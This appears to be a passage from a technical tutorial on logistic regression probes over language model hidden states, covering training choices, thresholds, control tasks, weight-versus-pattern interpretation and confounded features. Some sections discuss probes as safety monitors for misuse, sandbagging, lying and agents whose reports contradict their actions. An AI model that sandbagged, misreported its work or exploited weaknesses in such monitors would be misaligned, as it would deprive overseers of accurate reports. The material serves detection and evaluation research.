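# Logistic regression probes on language model hidden states and the detection of spurious dependence

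## Probes, hidden states and confounded features

A logistic regression probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. The property might be grammatical (is this word a verb?) or relevant to safety (is this user asking for help with a cyberattack?). Researchers train the probe on labelled examples without changing the language model. Probes take little compute to train and often score well, but a high score on texts that resemble the training texts does not show which features the probe uses. If another feature always accompanied the property in the training data, the probe may rely partly or entirely on that feature, which is called spurious dependence.

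### From tokens to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics", as Millière notes in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). For each token, the model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vector then goes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers, each of which adds something to it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe each token's running vector as a stream from which each component of the model takes its input and to which it adds its output.

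Feedforward networks and attention do most of the adding. Feedforward networks transform each token's vector separately, while attention moves information between tokens. In models that generate text from left to right, attention adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of information only from earlier tokens. Jurafsky and Martin use the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it" as an example. The sentence could go on to say that the chicken was too tired or the road was too wide, so the vector for "it" may at this point contain information about both the chicken and the road.

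A hidden state, or activation, is the vector for one token at one layer. By the middle layers it reflects much of the preceding text as well as its own token, so a single hidden state near the end of a passage can be enough to classify the whole passage. A passage of 200 tokens in a model with 40 layers yields 8,000 hidden states, each typically thousands of numbers long in a large model.

Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in a hidden state. The model learns by predicting the next token, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its internal parameters) to reduce the error. If some combination of the numbers rises whenever the text contains Python, that is a by-product of getting better at prediction. Nothing labels this combination, so a person can't identify it just by looking at the raw hidden state.

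### What a probe adds

To build a probe, a researcher runs labeled texts through the language model and saves the hidden states from a chosen layer. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from the hidden states. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in each hidden state, and logistic regression turns that sum into a probability. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on texts that were not used to train it.

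The main remaining choices are which layer to read and how to get a single score when there is one vector per token. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use a layer from the middle of the model, and the simplest of their probes scores every token and averages the scores. Other researchers score only the last token, or average the hidden states before scoring.

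The language model is frozen while the probe is trained, so training changes only the probe's weights. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which take readings without influencing what they measure. Unlike a thermometer, which arrives calibrated, a probe gets its calibration from whichever examples the researcher happened to collect. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, notes that a probe's score depends jointly on the language model, the data that trained the language model, the probe and the data that trained the probe, and that the effect of the probing data in particular had received little study.

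### Where probes came from and what they do now

Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when Arne Köhn and, separately, Abhijeet Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties the vectors encoded. Within a year or so, other groups had done the same with the hidden states of translation systems and with sentence vectors. Around the same time, Alain and Bengio, who were working on image classifiers, developed the idea as a way to diagnose badly trained networks and called their linear classifiers "probes". Millière also identifies a precedent in neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers on patterns of brain activity to decode what a subject is looking at or doing. Researchers can observe a neural network's internal states far more directly than they can observe a brain's with any scanner.

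For some years most of this work was about language. Linguists and computer scientists wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict words had also learned to encode parts of speech or sentence structure. BERT, a widely available Google model from 2018, drew so many of these studies that the field was nicknamed "BERTology". That research continues. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) fit probes to 19 snapshots of a model from its training to track when each of 12 linguistic concepts becomes readable.

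The newer use of probes is monitoring. Google has deployed them in its public Gemini models to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks, and Kramár and colleagues attribute their appeal mostly to low cost. Having a second language model check every conversation can double the bill, whereas a probe uses hidden states that the first model has already computed. In a common arrangement, the probe classifies the clear cases and a language model checks the doubtful ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) examines a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, as a possible first stage in this type of defence. A probe can also score each token as it appears, so it can flag a problem partway through an answer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes such a monitor and lists accuracy and engineering overhead among the remaining obstacles to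 wide adoption of probes.

Probe errors have different consequences in monitoring than in linguistics, where a probe that picked up the wrong feature led to a mistaken claim in a paper. A misuse monitor that picks up the wrong feature blocks a security engineer who was doing their job, or lets an attacker through.

### Spanish code and English prose

Suppose someone wants a probe that separates code from prose. They gather a pile of each, and by an accident of where the texts came from, all of the code sits among Spanish comments and explanations and all of the prose is in English. (The pairing comes from an experiment that set dozens of text features against one another to see which of them a classifier would follow.)

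The target concept, which the probe is meant to detect, is whether a passage is code or prose. The confounder is the passage's language, which correlates with the label in the training data but isn't something the person wanted the probe to detect. The two features combine to give four kinds of passage, and the training data contain only two of them.

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | in the training data, labelled "code" | missing |
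| Prose | missing | in the training data, labelled "prose" |

The two missing combinations, English code and Spanish prose, are the crossed cells.

The rules "give a high score to code" and "give a high score to Spanish" both fit every training example, as does any blend of the two. Which rule the probe learns therefore depends on how the hidden states are laid out and how the fitting procedure works. Testing on held-out passages does not reveal which rule it learned, because those passages come from the same two cells as the training examples, and a pure Spanish detector would classify them all correctly. The rules make different predictions only in the crossed cells. If the probe gives a high score to a cake recipe in Spanish, or a low one to a sorting function with English comments, it is relying on language.

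A probe can rely on a confounder to varying degrees. If it puts some weight on code and some on Spanish, the recipe gets an intermediate score that may fall on either side of the threshold. The dependence is spurious because the score changes when the confounder changes and the target concept does not.

Spanish is a confounder here only because the person building the probe wanted to detect code. For someone who wanted a language detector, Spanish would be the right feature and code would be the confounder. The hidden states and labels don't include the builder's intentions, so examining the training set as a table of vectors and labels can't reveal which feature was wanted. Somebody has to name the concept and then find or write the crossed cells.

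Real confounders tend to be harder to spot than the difference between Spanish and English. Harmful requests mostly sound harmful, for instance, so a probe for harm can perform well by detecting alarming vocabulary. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) examines whether such probes detect anything beyond the words of a prompt, and reports that they often flag benign prompts that merely sound bad. Harmful and benign requests overlap even more in cybersecurity, where Kramár and colleagues observe that an attacker's request looks much like a defender's everyday work.

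Sometimes the researcher creates the confounder. For example, genuine cases of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, are scarce, so a researcher might produce some by instructing a model to underperform. Every side effect of this procedure is then correlated with the label. The crossed cell that matters is sandbagging that arose without such instructions. The probe is meant to detect this kind of sandbagging, but the researcher has no examples of it.

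### Three questions about a feature

Discussions of probes often conflate whether the hidden states contain a feature, whether the probe uses it, and whether the language model uses it. These questions have different answers and require different evidence.

In the running example, the hidden states very likely contain both features, because a competent model continues Spanish text in Spanish and code with more code. To check, one can train a separate probe for each feature on data where the other feature varies freely. If the language probe predicts the language of new passages well, then language is decodable from the hidden states.

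A hidden state can contain information that a linear probe misses, because the probe detects only information in a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold more information, but a person can recognise the danger only from the photograph. Similarly, a later layer of a network cannot hold more information about the input than the earlier layers that feed it, but it may hold the useful part in a form that a simple classifier can read. A probe's success can also mislead, because a sufficiently flexible probe can memorise which words go with which labels. Researchers use control tasks, with randomly assigned labels, to see how much of a score comes from memorising.

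A probe's coefficients determine which features it uses. Code and language may be equally decodable from the same hidden states, while a probe fitted to Spanish code and English prose puts nearly all its weight on language and almost none on code. Evidence of which features the probe uses therefore has to come from its weights or from how its score changes when code and language vary separately.

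The remaining question is whether the language model uses the feature to produce its output. Belinkov regards the disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of probing, because the two are trained separately and the model's original task plays no part once the hidden states have been extracted. A good probe score establishes a correlation between hidden states and a property, but leaves open whether the property affects the model's output. For example, a hidden state might encode whether a passage uses British spelling even if the spelling has no effect on how the model answers an arithmetic question in that passage. According to Belinkov, early work largely assumed that the two were connected. Researchers now question that assumption. Millière states explicitly that decodability does not imply use, as do Wang and colleagues, and researchers who want to show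 use now intervene on the hidden states and observe how the output changes.

Part of the confusion comes from undefined terms. Belinkov collects papers that took a good probe score as a sign of the "quality" or "readability" of the hidden states, or the "extractability" of the information, often without saying what the term meant. But the mistake is easy to make even with clear terms. If the code probe gave high scores to Spanish recipes, this would not show that the language model treats Spanish as a kind of code. The language model had no role in choosing the lopsided training passages, and a different probe on the same hidden states might separate code from prose in all four cells. Even if such a probe existed, it would not show that the model uses the distinction when it picks the next word.

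### Two meanings of detection

"Detecting spurious dependence" with probes can mean two things. It can mean testing whether the probe itself relies on a spurious feature, for example whether a probe trained to detect code responds to Spanish instead, or whether one trained to detect harmful requests responds to alarming words. It can also mean using a probe to look for spurious dependence in a fine-tuned language model, another trained classifier, or a dataset.

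Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model to sort submissions into code and prose, using the same Spanish code and English prose. An auditor suspects that the model has learned to sort by language, which would be a shortcut, and trains a probe to detect language from the fine-tuned model's hidden states. The probe succeeds, but this is little evidence that the model sorts by language, because language was almost certainly decodable before the fine-tuning too. To show a shortcut, the auditor has to show that the model's classification changes when the language changes and the code stays the same.

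Checking the dataset is easier. The auditor can run a reliable language probe over the company's training passages and compare its scores with the labels. If nearly all the high scores for Spanish fall on passages labelled "code", language and label are confounded in the data, regardless of what any particular model learned from them.

All of this assumes that the language probe detects language. If an auditor had trained it on the company's own passages, with "Spanish" and "English" as the labels, it might equally well be detecting code. Either way, its predictions would show a perfect match between language and label on that dataset. The auditor also could not use it on the fine-tuned model's hidden states to determine whether the model sorts by language or, correctly, by code.

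## How the probe is trained

The choices made at each step of building a probe affect which feature it detects. The fitting is standard statistics, and most of the judgement goes into choosing the labels, layer, token position and threshold.

### Labels, layers and tokens

A logistic regression probe needs a yes-or-no label for every training example, and raw annotations don't always come in that form. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) wanted to detect answers containing claims that the source documents don't support. Their dataset had 15,090 answers with any unsupported text marked, so they labelled an answer 1 if it contained marked text and 0 otherwise. They then ran each answer and its documents through a language model that had not written the answers, and saved the model's hidden states.

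Running the model is routine, but small mismatches between training and testing can make the probe less accurate. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used different numerical precisions for training and testing, the probe's AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair in the wrong order.

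Probes usually work best when they read from the middle of the model. In the four models that Rathmayr and colleagues tried, the best layer was just past the midpoint, and reading from the final layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which tests probes for errors in financial question answering, reports that a layer two-thirds of the way up is close to optimal in three model families. A probe can also read from different points within a layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), which covers more than 54,000 probing evaluations of language models, reports only modest and inconsistent gains from moving from the final layer's output to the output at 60% depth. Reading at a normalisation step inside the layer worked better.

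Researchers often use validation data to choose the probe's layer, which can lead to a poor choice. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compared published lie-detection probes. For each probe, they used the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out examples from its training set. This rule gave layers 4 and 5 of a very deep model for two of the probes, so the researchers overrode it and used a separate dataset of deceptive role-play to pick layers 22 and 36. The rule probably failed because the held-out examples shared all the quirks of the training examples. If honest and dishonest examples differ in some shallow way, such as the wording of an instruction, a probe on an early layer can separate them perfectly, and the rule then selects that layer.

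Training a probe also requires choosing which token's hidden state to read. The last token of a text is a natural choice because its hidden state can contain information from all the text before it. Von Klinski and colleagues use the end-of-turn token for their own probe, which marks the end of the model's reply. This token means little by itself and is identical in every example, so differences between its hidden states must come from the preceding text. Others average hidden states over several tokens. Rathmayr and colleagues found that averaging over the answer beat reading a single token by at least 0.070 AUROC in all 28 combinations of model and layer they tested, though they did not try the end-of-turn token. The last token before the answer gave an AUROC of about 0.52, which is unsurprising because there was not yet an answer to judge.

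For a linear probe, averaging the hidden states and scoring the average gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores, as Kramár and colleagues do in their simplest probe. This is because a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. The equivalence does not hold when the highest token score is used instead. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that a direction fitted at the last token loses accuracy when researchers apply it to every token and keep the maximum. It is safer to train the probe on the same positions it will later score.

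### Standardising and fitting

Some dimensions of a hidden state vary far more than others. Most recipes therefore standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean over the training examples and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, a dimension with a large spread could move the score a lot with a small weight, so the penalty on large weights (described below) would have little effect on it, however useless the dimension was. After fitting, one can fold the rescaling into the weights, which leaves a single weighted sum over the raw hidden state.

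Write h for the (standardised) hidden state, w for the weight vector and b for a constant called the bias. The probe first computes the logit

z = w·h + b

where w·h means multiplying each weight by the matching number in h and adding up the results. The sigmoid function turns the logit into a probability:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. Solving the formula for the logit z gives z = log(p / (1 − p)), which is why people also call the logit the log-odds.

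Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction is. With a label y of 1 or 0, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For each example, only one of the two terms in the cross-entropy loss is nonzero. For a positive example, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the probe assigns to the positive class. This is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

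The gradient of the loss shows how it changes as the weights change, and for logistic regression it is unusually simple:

∂L/∂w = (p − y) h  and  ∂L/∂b = p − y

Gradient descent trains the probe by taking small steps against the gradient of the loss. Each example moves the weights along its own hidden state, in proportion to the probe's current error on that example.

In a two-dimensional example, the hidden state is h = (2, −1) and the label is y = 1. The weights and bias start at zero, and the bias stays there. The logit is 0, so p = 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The error p − y is −0.5, so the gradient is −0.5 × (2, −1) = (−1, 0.5). With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are w = (0.1, −0.05). The logit is now 0.1 × 2 + (−0.05) × (−1) = 0.25, so the probability rises to about 0.56 and the loss falls to 0.58.

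Real training repeats this many times, using the sum of the gradients from all the examples. The loss is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum, so different solvers should reach the same minimum if one exists.

Usually one also adds an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This adds λw to the gradient, so every step also pulls the weights back towards zero. In the popular Python routine documented in scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear model.LogisticRegression*, the user sets C, the inverse of the penalty's strength. Smaller values penalise more, and the default is 1.0. The quantity to minimise is then ½‖w‖² plus C times the summed loss. At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives

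w = C × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) hᵢ

with the sum running over the training examples. The finished weight vector is therefore a sum of training hidden states, each counted in proportion to the error that the probe still makes on it.

### What happens when the classes separate perfectly

Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and labelled examples are often scarce, so a linear probe can usually classify its training set perfectly, even if the labels are meaningless.

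When there are no more examples than dimensions, some weight vector will fit any labelling, barring exact coincidences among the hidden states. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) recounts Thomas Cover's result that, in large problems with labels assigned by coin flips, the two classes are almost certainly separable if the number of dimensions is more than half the number of examples. A probe on hidden states with 4,096 dimensions could thus fit random labels on about 8,000 texts. The paper then shows that if the labels depend on the features, separation needs even fewer dimensions for a given number of examples. Its proof assumes normally distributed features, and hidden states may not be normally distributed, so the exact threshold is only a guide.

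Without a penalty, no finite weight vector minimises the loss when the training classes are perfectly separable. If a weight vector puts every training example on the correct side of the decision boundary, doubling it doubles every logit, which moves every predicted probability closer to the correct label and lowers the loss. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, so the weights grow for as long as training continues.

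The direction of the weights does converge, however. Consider two correctly classified positive examples with logits of 5 and 10. The probe's errors on them are about 0.0067 and 0.000045, so the example nearer the decision boundary affects the weight update about 150 times as much. After the weights have doubled, the logits are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary affect where it ends up. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin solution, the boundary whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. The large margin results from the shape of the loss and the way gradient descent updates the weights, not from an explicit margin term in the loss.

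The weight vector turns towards the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. Its length grows like log t after t steps, and the gap between its direction and the maximum-margin direction typically shrinks like 1/log t. Halving the gap therefore takes the square of the number of steps, for example a million instead of a thousand. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t, so training can look finished long before the direction has converged. Soudry and colleagues also stress that the result is specific to gradient descent, and that adaptive methods such as Adam lead to a different solution. An unpenalised probe therefore finds the maximum margin only in the limit, and the result only roughly describes a probe stopped after 1,000 iterations.

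A penalty on large weights gives the training problem a single finite solution. Its direction generally differs from the maximum-margin direction but approaches it as the penalty shrinks to zero. A very strong penalty keeps the weights so small that all the probabilities stay near 0.5. If the classes are the same size, every example then has nearly the same size of error, and the formula for w above reduces to a multiple of the difference between the average positive and the average negative hidden state. Changing C therefore moves the probe between a boundary that depends on a few borderline examples and one that depends on all examples equally, and it also affects how much weight a confounder gets.

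Regularization strength, set by the parameter C, can also matter a good deal for ordinary accuracy. With the default C of 1.0, Rathmayr and colleagues' probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, with an AUROC of up to 0.9995, but reached only 0.786 to 0.851 on test data. Choosing C from 11 values, using only the training data, raised the test AUROC to between 0.886 and 0.900. Compressing the hidden states to 512 dimensions before fitting, with C left at its default, did nearly as well (0.879 to 0.894). Combining the two methods added little to using either one alone.

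### A published recipe

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) describes a probe trained to distinguish prompts that test a model (label 0) from prompts by people who want help (label 1). The test prompts come from three standard benchmarks, MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The others are the opening messages of conversations in ShareGPT, a public collection of chats.

The benchmark prompts were originally much longer than the chat messages, with a median of 248 characters against 113, so a probe could have told them apart by length alone. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark prompts into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chat messages for each bin. That left 1,076 prompts of each kind.

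Devbunova then ran every prompt in full through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. She saved the last token's hidden state, before the final normalisation, at ten layers between 8 and 31 (counting from 0), and trained one probe per layer. Scikit-learn's StandardScaler standardised the features using means and standard deviations from the training split only. Each probe was a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, C = 1.0 and at most 1,000 iterations. Five-fold cross-validation checked stability by splitting the training data into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, in rotation. The language model ran in 16-bit precision and the probes in 32-bit, with a random seed of 42.

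This method is typical and fairly careful, since many researchers would not have matched the lengths. It also illustrates the previous point, because with 2,152 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the probe could have separated the two groups under almost any labelling. Matching removes only the confounders that researchers thought of. Benchmark prompts also differ from chat messages in their formatting, and Devbunova's paper goes on to investigate this difference.

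### Thresholds and scores

To act on a probe's output, someone has to pick a threshold. The default is a probability of 0.5. A monitoring team would more often decide what share of harmless cases it is willing to flag, say 1%, and set the threshold so that 1% of known harmless examples score above it.

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, so it can make a probe look more useful than it is for monitoring, which requires a strict threshold. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, even a 1% false-alarm rate means about 10,000 false alarms. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained a probe to catch AI agents whose reports to the user contradicted what they had done. Its AUROC was 0.979, but with the threshold set for false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). It caught 56.8% at a 2% false-alarm rate and all of them at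 5%. The percentages are rough because there were so few deceptive runs, but a high AUROC is compatible with poor detection at strict thresholds because a few high-scoring harmless examples can force the threshold high enough to miss many deceptive runs.

Thresholds also transfer poorly to new settings. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fits a probe and a threshold in each of 20 domains and tests them in the others. The probes rank examples almost as well across domains (average AUROC 0.943) as within them (0.952). But a threshold set for 5% false alarms in one domain produces 26 to 31% false alarms at the 95th percentile of transfers. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), moving from textbook language to other registers similarly leaves the ranking usable but changes the scale of the scores. A team that deploys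 a probe in a new setting should expect to reset the threshold with examples from that setting.

Pooling different kinds of text into one test set can also inflate AUROC. In the data used by Rathmayr and colleagues, the share of answers with unsupported claims ranged from 17.8% to 64.3% depending on the task. A probe can raise its pooled AUROC just by giving higher scores to answers from tasks where errors are common. Their best probe had an AUROC of 0.894 on the pooled test set but averaged 0.859 within tasks.

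### Training with few positive examples

For some of the behaviours that people most want to catch, there may be only a few confirmed examples but plenty of normal ones. A probe can be trained on all the normal examples or on just enough to balance the classes. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) compared the two options on spam emails, using hidden states from Gemma-2-9b, and on dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct from the MASK benchmark. They trained probes on 1 to 150 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or a large fixed number (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). They repeated this with ten random seeds and tested the probes on balanced held-out data.

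Their linear probes used an L2 penalty with C = 1.0 and "balanced" class weights, which scale up the loss on the rarer class. With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts as much as 350 negatives. They kept no validation set for tuning, reasoning that anyone with only five positive examples would need them all for training.

The table shows what the extra negatives added compared with balanced training. The results are averaged over the five best of the probe designs Tyagi and Heimersheim tried, not all of which were linear. Recall is the share of positives caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. The probes for text-message spam were trained on emails.

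| Test data | 1–10 positives: AUROC | 1–10 positives: recall | 50–150 positives: AUROC | 50–150 positives: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| MASK honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

On familiar data, the extra negatives help when positives are very scarce, but the gain in AUROC mostly disappears once there are dozens of positives. The last row is less encouraging, possibly because more ordinary emails teach the probe what ordinary emails are like, which is of limited use for text messages. The extra negatives also cannot correct for a feature that the few positives share by accident and the negatives lack.

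Tyagi and Heimersheim also had gpt-4o-mini write additional spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real spam. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, and they suspect that the probes had begun to detect the style of the generated text. If so, the generated data had introduced a confounder. They acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern model, so the result may not carry over to subtle misbehaviour.

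### Control tasks and what they miss

A probe that can fit random labels may owe part of its score to its own ability to memorise rather than to the hidden states. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how much. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns one of 45 tags to each word. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed, so every "dog" might be tagged as an adverb. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

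Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real tags but also 92.8% on the random ones, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer.

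*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for always giving a word the same tag, even though a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. The ideal model for a control task only has to memorise a tag for each word, so control tasks are an odd comparison for a task that depends on context.

A more basic problem is that a control with shuffled labels can't reveal spurious dependence. If the probe trained on Spanish code and English prose detects only Spanish, it still scores 100% on new passages. A control probe trained with randomly shuffled labels scores about 50%, because no feature of the text now goes with the label. The selectivity is therefore 50 points, and it would be the same for a probe that detected code. Shuffling breaks the label's link to the confounder as well as its link to the concept, so the comparison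 can't tell the two apart. The Spanish detector hasn't memorised its training labels. It has learned a real feature of the hidden states, but that feature is language rather than code.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says high selectivity indicates that the hidden states genuinely encode the target property, but this follows only if nothing else in the data correlates with the label.

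A control can help with a confounder the researcher has already identified. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The control probe can still use position, so any performance the real probe achieves beyond the control's must come from something else. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

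Shuffling labels within each position works as a control only because successes and failures both occur at the same position. Shuffling within each language would leave every label in the Spanish and English passages unchanged, because all the Spanish passages are labelled "code" and all the English ones "prose". Selectivity would therefore be zero, even for a probe that detected code perfectly. Without Spanish prose or English code, no relabelling of the training data can show which feature the probe has learned.

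## What the weight vector shows about the features used

A probe's weights are easy to misread as evidence of which features it relies on, even though the weights and bias determine every score it gives. A dimension that carries no information about the label can have a large weight, and a confounder can change the score substantially even when no single weight is unusually large.

### What a single weight means

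The logit is z = w·h + b. If one dimension of the hidden state rises by 1 and all the others stay fixed, the logit changes by that dimension's weight. With a weight of 0.7, a rise of 1 roughly doubles the odds of the positive class (e^0.7 ≈ 2). A probability of 0.5 becomes 0.67, and one of 0.95 becomes 0.97.

Each weight describes the effect on the score of changing one dimension while the others stay fixed, but dimensions of a hidden state rarely change alone. Translating a passage from English into Spanish changes many dimensions at once, some with positive weights and some with negative ones, and the score depends only on the weighted sum. Training also sets all the weights jointly, so the weight on one dimension may correct for something that another dimension picks up.

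### A large weight on a channel with no information

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) gave the standard demonstration in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They were worried about researchers who read a classifier's weights as a map of the brain regions involved in a task. In their extreme example, a surgeon who trusted such a map could cut in the wrong place.

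Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a strong distractor, such as the heartbeat. The second records only the distractor. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The weights are equal in magnitude, although the second channel contains none of the signal.

A second example shows that the uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. Two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in the first channel. Within each class the channels vary with covariance matrix

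Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The variances are 1.02 and 0.15, and the −0.30 means that the channels tend to move in opposite directions. Haufe and colleagues use linear discriminant analysis, an older linear classifier with a closed formula. (For normally distributed classes with a shared covariance, logistic regression has the same direction in the limit of unlimited data, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* notes.) The formula multiplies the inverse of the covariance matrix by the difference between the class means:

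w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) = (1/0.063) × [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02] × (3, 0) ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

The weight vector is proportional to (1, 2), so the channel with no class information gets twice the weight of the channel that has all of it.

The second channel receives weight because it helps remove noise from the first. Within a class, regressing the first channel's noise on the second channel gives a slope of −0.30/0.15 = −2, so the best estimate of that noise is −2x₂. Subtracting this estimate from the first channel gives x₁ + 2x₂. With equally large classes, using this weighted sum instead of the first channel alone reduces the error rate from about 7% to about 1%.

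Statisticians call the second channel a suppressor variable. It influences the model's decision but has no statistical relation to the target, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that only features with such a relation should count as important. Someone checking a probe for spurious dependence also has reason to care about influence on the decision, because anything that changes the suppressor alone will change the score.

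Switching to an off-the-shelf explanation method doesn't help. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that several popular methods for scoring input importance, including gradient-based ones, reduce to the weight vector when the model is linear. These methods therefore also assign importance to suppressors.

### From weights to an activation pattern

Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to ask a different question of the same classifier. The weight vector is a filter, a recipe for extracting a score from the hidden state. The activation pattern describes how strongly each dimension varies together with that score. For a single score the conversion is

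a = Cov(h) w / Var(z)

where Cov(h) is the covariance matrix of the hidden states over all the examples, both classes together. Each entry of a is the covariance between one dimension and the logit, divided by the variance of the logit. The division rescales the whole vector and leaves its direction alone.

In the two-channel example, the gap between the classes adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of the first channel, making it 3.27. Leaving out the division, the pattern is

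[3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15] × (1, 2) = (2.67, 0)

The resulting pattern is proportional to (1, 0). The conversion has removed the suppressor and left the one channel in which the classes differ. It always does this for linear discriminant analysis without a penalty, because the pattern is then proportional to the difference between the class means.

The result is only approximate with a penalty, so *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) illustrates complete removal with the unpenalised classifier. A very strong L2 penalty would push the weights in the example towards (1, 0), and the pattern would become (3.27, −0.30). The second channel would then have no weight but a small entry in the pattern, because its noise is correlated with the first channel's.

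Haufe and colleagues also simulated 64 channels on a grid, where the signal made up 10% of the data and a distractor made up 60%. They fitted logistic regression to 100 such datasets of 1,000 examples each and compared the weights and patterns with the true layout of the signal. The weights correlated with the true layout at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty, while the patterns correlated with it at 0.96 to 0.99. In one corner of the grid, which contained only the distractor, all the classifiers had large weights. These weights were stable enough across repetitions to pass a significance test, so a statistically significant weight does not show that a channel contains signal.

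Weights and patterns differ at least as much in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares them for 150 probes on two models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median similarity between a probe's weight vector and its own pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The pattern pointed in almost the same direction as the difference of class means, with a similarity of 0.99. The weights were also less stable than the patterns. The paper fits each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, so any two versions share three quarters of their training questions. For the least similar pair of versions of each probe, the median similarity was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the patterns.

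### Confounders in the pattern

The pattern doesn't show which features a probe relies on, because a feature can vary together with the score without contributing to it.

Suppose that the probe for code, again trained on Spanish code and English prose, reads hidden states with just two dimensions. The first is +1 for code and −1 for prose, and the second is +1 for Spanish and −1 for English, with independent noise of variance 0.1 added to each. With equal numbers of both kinds of passage, the covariance matrix of the training data is [1.1, 1; 1, 1.1].

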